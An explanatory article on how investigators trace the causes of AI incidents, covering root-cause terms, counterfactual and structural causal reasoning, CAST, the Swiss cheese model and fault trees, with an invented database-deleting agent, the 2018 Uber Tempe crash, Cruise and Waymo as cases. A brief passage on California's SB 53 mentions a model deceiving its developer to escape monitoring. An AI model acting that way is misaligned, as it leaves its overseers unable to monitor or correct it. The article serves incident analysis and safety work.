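# How the causes of AI incidents are traced: contributing factors, feedback loops and where to intervene

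## What counts as the cause of an AI incident

Causal analysis of AI incidents establishes why an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or nearly caused harm, and what would prevent a recurrence. The analysts may be the developer's own engineers, a government accident board, or outside researchers who have only what the company has published. Most of their methods come from aviation, shipping, the chemical industry and workplace safety, where investigators have argued for decades over what a cause is. The vocabulary from those fields is useful for AI with some adjustments, but parts of it are still disputed.

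### Incidents and near misses

Many later frameworks build on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, health includes mental health, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. The word "indirectly" matters most for the study of causes,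 because it covers events in which the AI system was one of several conditions that led to the harm.

Definitions differ on near misses. Perset and Aranda class them as AI hazards, a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, includes both harms and near harms. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) use two robots to explain when its editors count an event as a near harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter in Chris Johnson's 2003 handbook on accident reporting, describes an older theory that can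 lead to the opposite conclusion, since it defines a near miss as a case where parts of the system adapt to a disturbance before any loss occurs.

Legislators also disagree about whether an incident must have caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the European Union's AI Act with California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models. The AI Act's reporting deadlines apply to "serious incidents" that have already done harm. SB 53's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

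These differences determine which events people investigate. Near misses can expose the same weaknesses as accidents, without the victims. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting among the design choices for the United States. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. For tracing causes, it is clearest to use "AI incident" for an event in which harm happened and "near miss" for one that could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

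### Immediate cause, contributing factor, root cause

An invented case shows how the terms for causes apply. A firm that sells garden furniture online uses an agent to tidy its database. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The database holds two tables that someone could fairly call old: a leftover test copy, and the live customer table, which the firm plans to replace next month. An employee types "delete the old customer table", meaning the test copy, but the agent deletes the live one. The agent's account has write permission, so the command goes through. The nightly backup had stopped working six days earlier without anyone noticing, so the firm loses six days of orders instead of one.

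The immediate cause is the last event or action in the chain before the harm, here the agent's delete command. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it alone. The ambiguous instruction and the write permission were both contributing factors. The broken backup was another, because it made the loss larger even though it did not cause the deletion.

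A root cause is a cause far enough back in the chain that removing it would prevent similar incidents as well as this one. One candidate is the firm's setup script, which gives every new agent the administrator's account, so nobody has to decide what access each agent needs. A clearer instruction would have saved the table that afternoon, but an account limited to the test tables would also have protected the live data against a typing error, a different misreading, or hostile text planted on a web page that the agent reads.

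Safety bodies make these distinctions a little differently. *Investigating accidents and incidents*, a workbook from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines a root cause as the event or failing "from which all other causes or failings spring", and adds that root causes generally lie in management, planning or organisation. NEBOSH, a British body that sets health and safety examinations, explains the workbook's terms in *Confirmation of incident definitions immediate underlying and root causes*. It gives a blade or a dust as the immediate cause of an injury and the removed guard as an "underlying" cause. By that definition, A and B would be underlying causes.

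The OECD's reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has a narrower purpose. The person who files a report states how the AI system relates to the incident. "Direct cause" means that the system was the primary reason for the incident, and "contributing factor" means that it played a secondary role. The other options are failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law, and a reporter may tick several. The furniture firm could tick "direct cause" for the agent's deletion and "human error" for the way someone configured its account. The form would then record the AI system's role, but not whether A or B is the better place for a repair.

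### The counterfactual test

Investigators use a counterfactual test to decide whether a condition counts as a cause. They ask, or check by rerunning the agent, whether the harm would still have happened if that one condition had been different. Lawyers call a version of this the but-for test. If the agent had had read-only permission, its command would have failed. If the instruction had given the test table's exact name, the agent would very probably have deleted the right table, so both A and B pass. If the employee sent the message on a Friday but the agent would have done the same on a Tuesday, the day fails the test and counts as context.

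Physical accidents often have the same structure. In July 1999 a fire broke out in the engine room of the bulk carrier *Nanticoke* after fuel sprayed from a poorly sealed filter on a generator and met a hot surface. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* explains that the leak and the ignition source were each necessary for the fire, and together they were enough. The ignition source remained uncertain. It may have been an uncovered exhaust manifold or an indicator tap that stuck out of the cylinder head. If both were hot enough, covering only one might not have prevented the fire.

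That possibility exposes a weakness of the test. Suppose the furniture firm also runs a nightly clean-up script with the wrong table name in it, and the agent and the script send the delete command in the same second. Neither passes the test, because the table would have been deleted without it. An investigator who applied the test mechanically to this case, which philosophers call overdetermination, would have to conclude that nothing on the list caused the loss. Yet both matter, since a firm that repairs only the agent will lose the table to the script.

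The editors of the AI Incident Database use a question of the same form. Atherton and McGregor ask whether, without the AI system, the specific harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way". An editor who applied this question strictly would leave the agent in the two-deleter case out of the record. But they describe the question as usually sufficient and say a system need not be the sole or dominant cause, so an editor could still include the agent.

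### Setting a variable and recomputing

A structural causal model, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, gives such reasoning a definite form. The model is a list of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from its direct causes. In the original case, let A be 1 if the instruction is ambiguous, B be 1 if the agent has write permission, and D be 1 if the live table disappears. The rule for the deletion is then:

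D = A × B

On the day of the incident, A and B were both 1, so D was 1. To test the permission, the investigator fills in the actual values from the logs, sets B to 0 regardless of what normally determines it, and recomputes everything that depends on B. Pearl writes this operation as do(B = 0). It gives D = 1 × 0 = 0, so the table survives. Setting A to 0 instead also gives D = 0.

In the case with two deleters, let G be 1 if the agent sends the command and S be 1 if the script does. The rule is now D = max(G, S), because one command is enough. Setting either G or S to 0 leaves D at 1, so the simple test identifies neither as a cause. Setting both to 0 saves the table. Pearl and Joseph Halpern built a definition of actual causation around this observation. Roughly, a factor counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it once the analyst holds certain other variables at suitable values, and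 the definition limits which values are allowed. The agent and the script both count as causes, because each determines the outcome when the other is switched off.

Overwriting a variable differs from observing it, and incident records contain mostly observations. Suppose the furniture firm looks back over 2,000 agent jobs. In some of them, a human reviewer checked the agent's commands before they ran. The firm had sent most of its reviewers to the risky jobs.

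| Kind of job | Data losses with a reviewer | Data losses without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 90 in 900 (10%) | 20 in 100 (20%) |
| Routine | 1 in 100 (1%) | 18 in 900 (2%) |
| All | 91 in 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 in 1,000 (3.8%) |

Within each kind of job, reviewers halve the rate of loss, even though the overall rate is more than twice as high for jobs with a reviewer. If the kind of job is the only thing that influenced where reviewers went, the model predicts about 110 losses (5.5%) with all 2,000 jobs reviewed and about 220 (11%) with none reviewed. The firm can use the raw comparison to estimate the risk of loss when it learns that a job had a reviewer, but it wants to know what happens if it assigns one.

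The method's results are only as accurate as its rules. The furniture case is invented, so its rule can be a simple multiplication. Nobody can write down the rule for how the wording of an instruction determines what a large language model does, so for real agents investigators mostly have to change the factor and run the system again.

### The dispute over "root cause"

The case for looking for root causes is that inquiries tend to end too early. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, describes how investigators often identify the part or person that failed, name the type of failure and its immediate cause, and stop, while the underlying causes go on producing similar mishaps. If the furniture firm's inquiry ended with "the agent made a mistake", the firm would buy a different agent and give it the same administrator's account.

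The "five whys", a technique from the car maker Toyota that the engineer Taiichi Ohno made famous, is meant to prevent this. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds. Why did the orders vanish? The agent deleted the live table. Why was it able to? Its account had write permission. Why did the account have that permission? The setup script gives every agent the administrator's account. Why does the script do that? An engineer wrote it for human administrators, before the firm had any agents. Why did nobody revise it? No one at the firm is responsible for what agents may do. The inquiry has moved from one bad command to a gap in the organisation, which needs a different repair.

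A colleague could start from the same loss and reach a different cause. Why did the agent delete the live table? The instruction was ambiguous. Why did the employee write it that way? She did not know that the agent could see two tables that fitted the description. Why didn't she know? Nobody had trained her to use the agent. Why had nobody trained her? The firm introduced the agent in a week. Every answer is true, but the firm would now buy training and leave the administrator's account in place. When a "why" has two true answers, people using the technique usually keep one and drop the other.

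Critics of the phrase think the problem goes beyond careless use. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the choice of a first event is arbitrary, since someone can always add an earlier one. She says investigators stop when they reach something familiar or something they feel able to correct, or when they run out of information. She would rather they ask why the controls that should have kept the system safe didn't. In 2009, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, with Jonas Lundberg and Carl Rollenhagen, studied eight Swedish investigation manuals. They summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find", meaning that a manual's assumptions about how accidents happen shape the causes its users report. Sidney Dekker, who writes on human error, goes further and argues that investigators construct causes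 rather than find them.

The *Nanticoke* case supports the critics. An earlier modification to the filter had removed the grooves that helped a copper gasket to seal. The ship carried no spare gaskets, so the engineer softened the old one by heating it and used it again. A hot surface on the generator was exposed. The duty engineer then left for a fire drill, and the chief engineer kept watch from a control room with no view of the generator. A shipowner, a filter designer and a maritime regulator could each pick a different "root" cause from this list and still have the facts right.

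The facts alone therefore don't establish a single root cause. The working definition given earlier withstands this objection because it allows several root causes and ties each to a checkable claim that removing it would stop this kind of incident. The setup script meets that standard fairly well, but "poor safety culture" does not until somebody says what removing it would involve. The investigator still has to decide what "this kind" covers. Permissions come first if the firm cares about agents that delete the wrong data, but the backup is a stronger candidate if it cares about lost orders from any source. There is also little evidence that one technique finds better answers than another. Johnson's chapter noted in 2003 that few investigations had compared the usefulness of such methods.

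### Feedback loops and intervention points

A chain of whys assumes that causes run in one direction. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its surroundings, and those changes affect its later inputs or training data. If the furniture firm's agent wrongly writes in a shared file that the live table is obsolete, other agents that read the file the next day will treat the error as evidence and repeat it. Finding the original error will not by itself stop them from repeating it.

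An intervention point is a place in the causal chain where a change could prevent or reduce the harm. The furniture firm has several: the wording of instructions, the permission, a rule that a person must confirm each deletion, and the backup, which would not prevent deletions but would limit what the firm loses. An intervention point does not have to be a root cause. The best one may be late in the chain, where a single change can catch errors with many different causes.

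### Why AI incidents are harder to trace

Software engineers have traced faults for decades, and much of their practice applies to AI incidents. That practice depends heavily on reproducing the fault, which is often difficult with AI systems. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random from weighted candidates, so an agent given the same instruction may choose the live table in one run and the test copy in the next. Ordinary programs have intermittent faults too, but in a language model this variation is part of normal operation. In an agent, a small difference at an early step can alter every later step.

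The counterfactual test then becomes a comparison of rates. Suppose the firm repeats the job 20 times on a copy of its database, and the agent deletes the live table in 6 runs. The firm then clarifies the instruction and repeats the job another 20 times, with no deletions. The wording evidently matters, but this result does not show that the new wording is safe. If the agent still deleted the live table in one run out of ten, 20 runs would pass without a deletion about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). For rare failures, a convincing test may take thousands of runs.

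Another difficulty is that nobody wrote the agent's behaviour. An engineer can open the clean-up script, find the wrong table name and correct it. The agent's tendency to interpret "old" as "due for replacement" is somewhere in the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusted. Investigators can change the instruction or the tools and see what happens, but they can seldom identify the part of the model responsible, and retraining the model to fix one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere.

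The evidence is also scattered and often private. The instruction may be with a customer, the activity logs with the company that runs the agent, and the model and its training data with the developer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single party can see every sign of harm, that companies deploying a system may not be able to monitor everything users supply to it, and that current agents' memory systems may not keep enough for an investigation. Fuller logs would help but would reduce users' privacy. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Outsiders usually have even less evidence, perhaps a press report and a company statement. If the developer has since replaced the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run, even with a complete log.

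## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: immediate cause, contributing factors and organisation

Investigators of the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car had most of the evidence that is usually missing after AI incidents. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data, records of how the software interpreted it, video of the woman in the driver's seat and her phone's streaming records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second.

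### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator employed by Uber sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software had been driving for 19 minutes when the radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
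|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down since about 6.0 |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
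| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path; one-second wait begins | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 41 | Wait ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Steers left |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That error need not have been fatal, since a car should also brake for a bicycle in its way. The more serious fault was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so each time it relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no past movement. It then assumed she would move as such objects usually do, with a vehicle or bicycle following its lane and an unknown object staying still. A steady "pedestrian"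 label might have helped, because the software could project a pedestrian's path from her observed speed. But its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the things a pedestrian might intend to do.

Uber's engineers had also restricted emergency braking. When a situation called for hard braking, the software waited one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. The software did not alert her when the wait began. After that second, it braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding 0.71 g, about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

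Removing the one-second wait would therefore have changed little by itself. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could no longer stop within the software's braking limit, so the alert would have come a second sooner but the car still wouldn't have braked hard. Police calculated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which was more than the software allowed. Braking that hard from 43 mph takes about 68 feet, and the recorded speeds put the car roughly 73 feet from the point of impact. In theory, full braking at that moment could just have stopped the car in time, but brakes take a moment to build up force, so a slow impact is the more cautious estimate. To get that result, Uber would have had to change the wait, the braking limit and the rule against braking merely to soften a crash.

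The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system on. The car missed her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

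The operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Streaming records showed a television programme playing throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged test events, but its data showed no input. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

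### Why the operator comes first

The NTSB sums up an investigation by stating the probable cause and then the contributing factors. Its statement on the Tempe crash begins with "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone.

The board found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when people supervise a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board did not list the software as a separate factor, but its findings describe the software's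 faults as limitations that Uber should have expected in an experimental system and guarded against.

About five months before the crash, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber's test unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Arizona required no application or safety plan as long as someone was in the car.

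The most likely reason for the order is that the operator was the last safeguard and the counterfactual test gives a fairly clear answer in her case. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. No one can test whether a better safety culture would have changed the outcome that night. But Volvo's braking system, had it been enabled, would probably also have prevented the crash or reduced its severity, and simulations and a track test support this. The counterfactual test alone therefore doesn't explain why her failure is the probable cause and the disabled system is one finding among many.

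The NTSB named the operator first, but it does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Still, only she was held criminally liable. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) recounts that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

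In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Abhishek Gupta, summarising an article in Wired, objected to blaming only the operator when several parties shared responsibility. Streetsblog pointed to the road, which had a 45 mph limit at a spot where pedestrians had crossed before. The median had brick paving that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the paving with rocks after the crash.

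The NTSB's evidence also weakens the case for starting with the operator. Its analysis reviews decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He also saw complacency at Uber, which had dropped the second crew member when testing was going well. Still, complacency explains wandering attention better than it explains watching a television programme. The operator knew that Uber banned phones, and on an earlier pass along the same road she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

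### The same facts in a CAST analysis

Nancy Leveson designed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method that does not rank causes. It uses an accident model called Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in which accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a hazardous process fail to keep it within safe limits. Each controller acts on a model of the process and updates that model from feedback. If the controller's model is wrong, control can fail even though every component works as its designers intended.

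An analyst using CAST collects the facts, draws the control structure and asks why each controller's actions made sense at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses across the whole structure and plans changes.

At Tempe, the software and the operator both controlled the car. Uber's engineers decided what the software could do, and its operations managers decided who sat in the car and which rules applied to them. Arizona regulated driving on its roads, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulated vehicle safety at the federal level. Instructions ran from the regulators down through the company to the software and the operator, and feedback was supposed to run back up through alerts, cabin video, incident reports and safety filings.

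| Controller | Responsibility | Model of the situation | Action | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Drive the route and avoid collisions | An object standing still or following the next lane | No hard braking; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Its designers feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | The car could handle this route | Watched her phone | She had completed the route 73 times, with no reprimand on record |
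| Uber's engineers | Keep the software's limitations from endangering the public | An attentive operator would cover the gaps | Disabled Volvo's braking and limited their own | The two systems interfered with each other |
| Uber's operations managers | Staff the cars and enforce the rules | A new tablet had made the second job easy | Cut crews to one; rarely checked video | They could put more cars on the road |
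| Arizona | Regulate driving on state roads | A person in the car was protection enough | Required no safety plan | Its special rules covered cars with nobody inside |
| NHTSA | Set vehicle safety standards | Voluntary guidance would do for now | Left safety reports optional and did not evaluate them | Binding rules might hold back a new technology |

Uber's reasons are the ones it gave investigators. The models attributed to the operator and the regulators are inferred from their conduct, and a CAST team would want to interview the people involved before relying on these inferences.

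In this analysis, the crash looks like a failure of two controllers, the software and the operator, that each depended on the other. The software withheld braking so that the operator could act, but she behaved as though the software would cope. Under Uber's protocol, she was expected to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which made the handover harder. By the time the software registered an emergency, about a second remained, and she had to notice the danger without an alert.

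The analysis also shows that Uber already had information it needed. Its instructors used motorised dummies to train operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The company's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no category for people who meant to cross mid-block. Uber also handled 18 phone violations as individual misconduct, when they could have prompted managers to ask whether one person could do the job at all. A separate safety department might have passed such information from the training staff to the engineers.

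CAST has weaknesses too. The analyst has to decide where the control structure ends, and a different analyst might add Volvo, which enabled Uber to switch off Volvo's braking system, or the city that laid the brick paving. CAST also doesn't rank the flaws by importance, so a firm that can afford only two repairs has to choose them some other way.

### Holes in the defences

The psychologist James Reason developed the better-known "Swiss cheese" model in the 1990s. It treats each safeguard as a slice with holes in it. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator looking at her phone, and others are latent conditions that managers or designers created long before. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

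The Tempe crash fits the Swiss cheese model easily. The slices, or layers of protection, were the software, Volvo's braking, the operator, the second crew member, Uber's supervision and the state's oversight. Uber had removed Volvo's braking and the second crew member before the crash. The NTSB reasoned similarly when it wrote of "layers of safety redundancy". The model explains well why a tolerable weakness in experimental software became deadly, and a company can use it to count its remaining protections.

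The Swiss cheese diagram is less helpful for explaining how the holes came to line up. At Tempe the slices did not fail independently, though readers of the diagram can easily assume that they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that software misses one hazard in 100 and an attentive operator misses one in ten of those. Together they miss one in 1,000. Engineers then improve the software until it misses only one in 500. The operator sees fewer errors, relaxes and now misses half of those that remain. The pair still misses one hazard in 1,000 (1/500 × 1/2), so the fivefold improvement in the software has not made the pair any safer. CAST helps reveal this kind of dependence because analysts use it to examine what each controller learns from the others. Reason wrote about holes that open, close and move, so the flaw is more in how people use the diagram than in his theory.

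### Recommendations and repairs

The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to organisations rather than operators, although it named an operator's failure as the probable cause. To address Uber's weak risk management, it asked the company to finish building a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. To address the gap in state oversight, it asked Arizona to make developers explain in their applications how they would manage crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications before granting a permit. It asked NHTSA to make developers' safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to adopt the measures proposed for Arizona.

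Uber had made many changes before the report came out. By December 2018, its software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer waited before emergency braking. Volvo's system stayed on because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency. Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash. However, Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers already knew the case.

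The wider measures were less successful. Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements when the NTSB published its report. NHTSA (2020) replied to the board in March 2020, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. This gives the regulator data after an accident, but the NTSB had wanted a review before testing.

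### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. A driverless Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then dragged her beneath it during a manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a safe state. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that several sensors had registered signs of her under the car, but the software did not recognise the situation. The manoeuvre was a safeguard that caused part of the harm, which does not fit easily into a model in which safeguards only block hazards. Much of the public account comes from a law firm and an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired after failing to volunteer that its car had dragged the woman. By contrast, the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash independently, which is one reason some people want a similar body for AI.

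The NTSB's current investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began with near misses. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, none involving a collision. The board is examining the cases together, which makes it easier to find a shared cause than studying only one would.

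The NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident of 12 January again include a human error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a remote agent, who assists Waymo's cars from a distance, mistakenly answered "No". An investigator using CAST would also ask what the agent could see and why one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

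The board is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, leaving her with minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, whereas its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This counterfactual puts the human "in this same situation", but a careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are supposed to behave in such places.

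Waymo updated its software to address the school-bus violations by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, notes that Waymo reports no citations since March. The later incidents show that the update did not remove every cause, but they don't rule out that it had some effect, because the number of incidents also depends on how many buses the cars met before and after the change.

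## Finding causes in public incident reports with fault trees

Few people who study AI incidents have the kind of evidence that the NTSB had at Tempe. Most work from news stories, court filings and company statements. They can nearly always learn from these what a system was for and whom it harmed, and sometimes how its developer built it, but they seldom learn which fault caused the harm. They can still list the possible causes and work out which combinations would have been enough to produce the harm. Fault trees, a method from reliability engineering, suit this task because an analyst can draw one without access to the system.

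### The AI Incident Database and its labels for causes

Much of this work starts from the AI Incident Database. Its editors give each incident a number and file every report about it under that number. McGregor (2020) wanted readers to have several viewpoints because people often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). Public databases built from news reports now hold thousands of incidents (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

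People can search collections of that size by cause only if someone has labelled the causes. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) introduces a set of such labels, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. ("Open source" here means publicly known.) An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from press reports. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal and expert knowledge of such systems to infer the system's methods, and finally the technical failures that probably caused the harm.

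Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential one "probably" did. Both words describe the annotator's confidence, so a cause can count as known even if nobody outside the company has examined the system.

The paper's worked example is Incident 72. In October 2017 a Palestinian man who worked in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer, with "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal label, "translation", comes directly from the news reports. Similar incidents in the database include a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. One news report mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine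 translation, which supports the method label "neural network". Another passage described how Arabic's many dialects are hard for translation software. That passage, combined with expert knowledge about languages for which developers have little text, led to two failure labels, "limited training data" and "distributional bias" (roughly, skewed training data).

Neither the reporters nor the annotators had seen Facebook's training data. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* relayed a more specific explanation from the newspaper Haaretz, in which Arabic speakers said that the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but could look like another word. A system trained on too little Arabic text might well make such a mistake, but the cause could also be a fault in how the software handled that one word.

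The labels also omit the role of the police. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, but GMF covers only technical failures. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

In their first round, expert annotators labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 failure causes and marked just over half of all their labels as potential. The counts on the database's page suggest which causes annotators most often have to guess. The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", meaning that a system did badly on inputs unlike those it had learned from. Reporters can often observe this from outside. The most common potential failure, with 26 incidents, is "limited dataset". It is not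 among the five most common known failures, perhaps because outsiders can rarely check what a company trained its system on.

### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree begins with the harm, which analysts call the top event. The analyst asks what could have produced it, then asks the same about each answer, until the remaining events, called basic events, are simple enough to need no further explanation. Gates show how the events combine. Under an AND gate, every event must happen to produce the one above, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Unlike a chain of whys, a fault tree can show more than one cause for the same event.

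In the fault tree for incident 72, the top event is the arrest of a man over a harmless post. An AND gate below it joins two causes: the software mistranslated the caption, and the police acted on the translation without asking an Arabic speaker. An OR gate below the mistranslation shows that it could have come from either limited training data or a fault in handling the particular word.

The analyst then lists the cut sets. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016), a survey of such methods, defines a cut set as a combination of basic events that can cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if it stops being one when the analyst removes any event from it. Incident 72 has two minimal cut sets:

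- limited training data, and no Arabic-speaking reader
- a fault in handling the word, and no Arabic-speaking reader

Under both technical explanations, no Arabic speaker read the post before the arrest. A rule requiring one to do so would therefore have protected the man whichever explanation is right, as long as the officer read the post correctly. Outsiders can reach that conclusion without Facebook's data, but not from the GMF labels, which describe only the software.

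Analysts can also use a fault tree to find what would have prevented an incident. *BFL* (2022), which sets out a logic for reasoning about fault trees, defines a minimal path set as a smallest set of events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen. Incident 72 has two such sets, so it could have been prevented either by having an Arabic-speaking reader or by fixing both possible faults in the translation.

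Trees drawn this way depend on what the analyst thinks to include, and an omitted event can't appear in any cut set. They also depend on the reporting. If the reporter had never asked about the police procedure, the analyst's tree would have covered only the software.

### Putting numbers on a tree

Suppose a firm runs an agent that sometimes attempts a destructive command. The command takes effect only if something lets it through. In this invented tree, A is the attempt, B is an open permission and C is an exposed credential, such as an administrator's password in a file that the agent can read. In any one job, A has a probability of 0.1, B of 0.2 and C of 0.05. The top event is:

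A AND (B OR C)

The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. All three events together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the attempt would still succeed if either B or C were missing.

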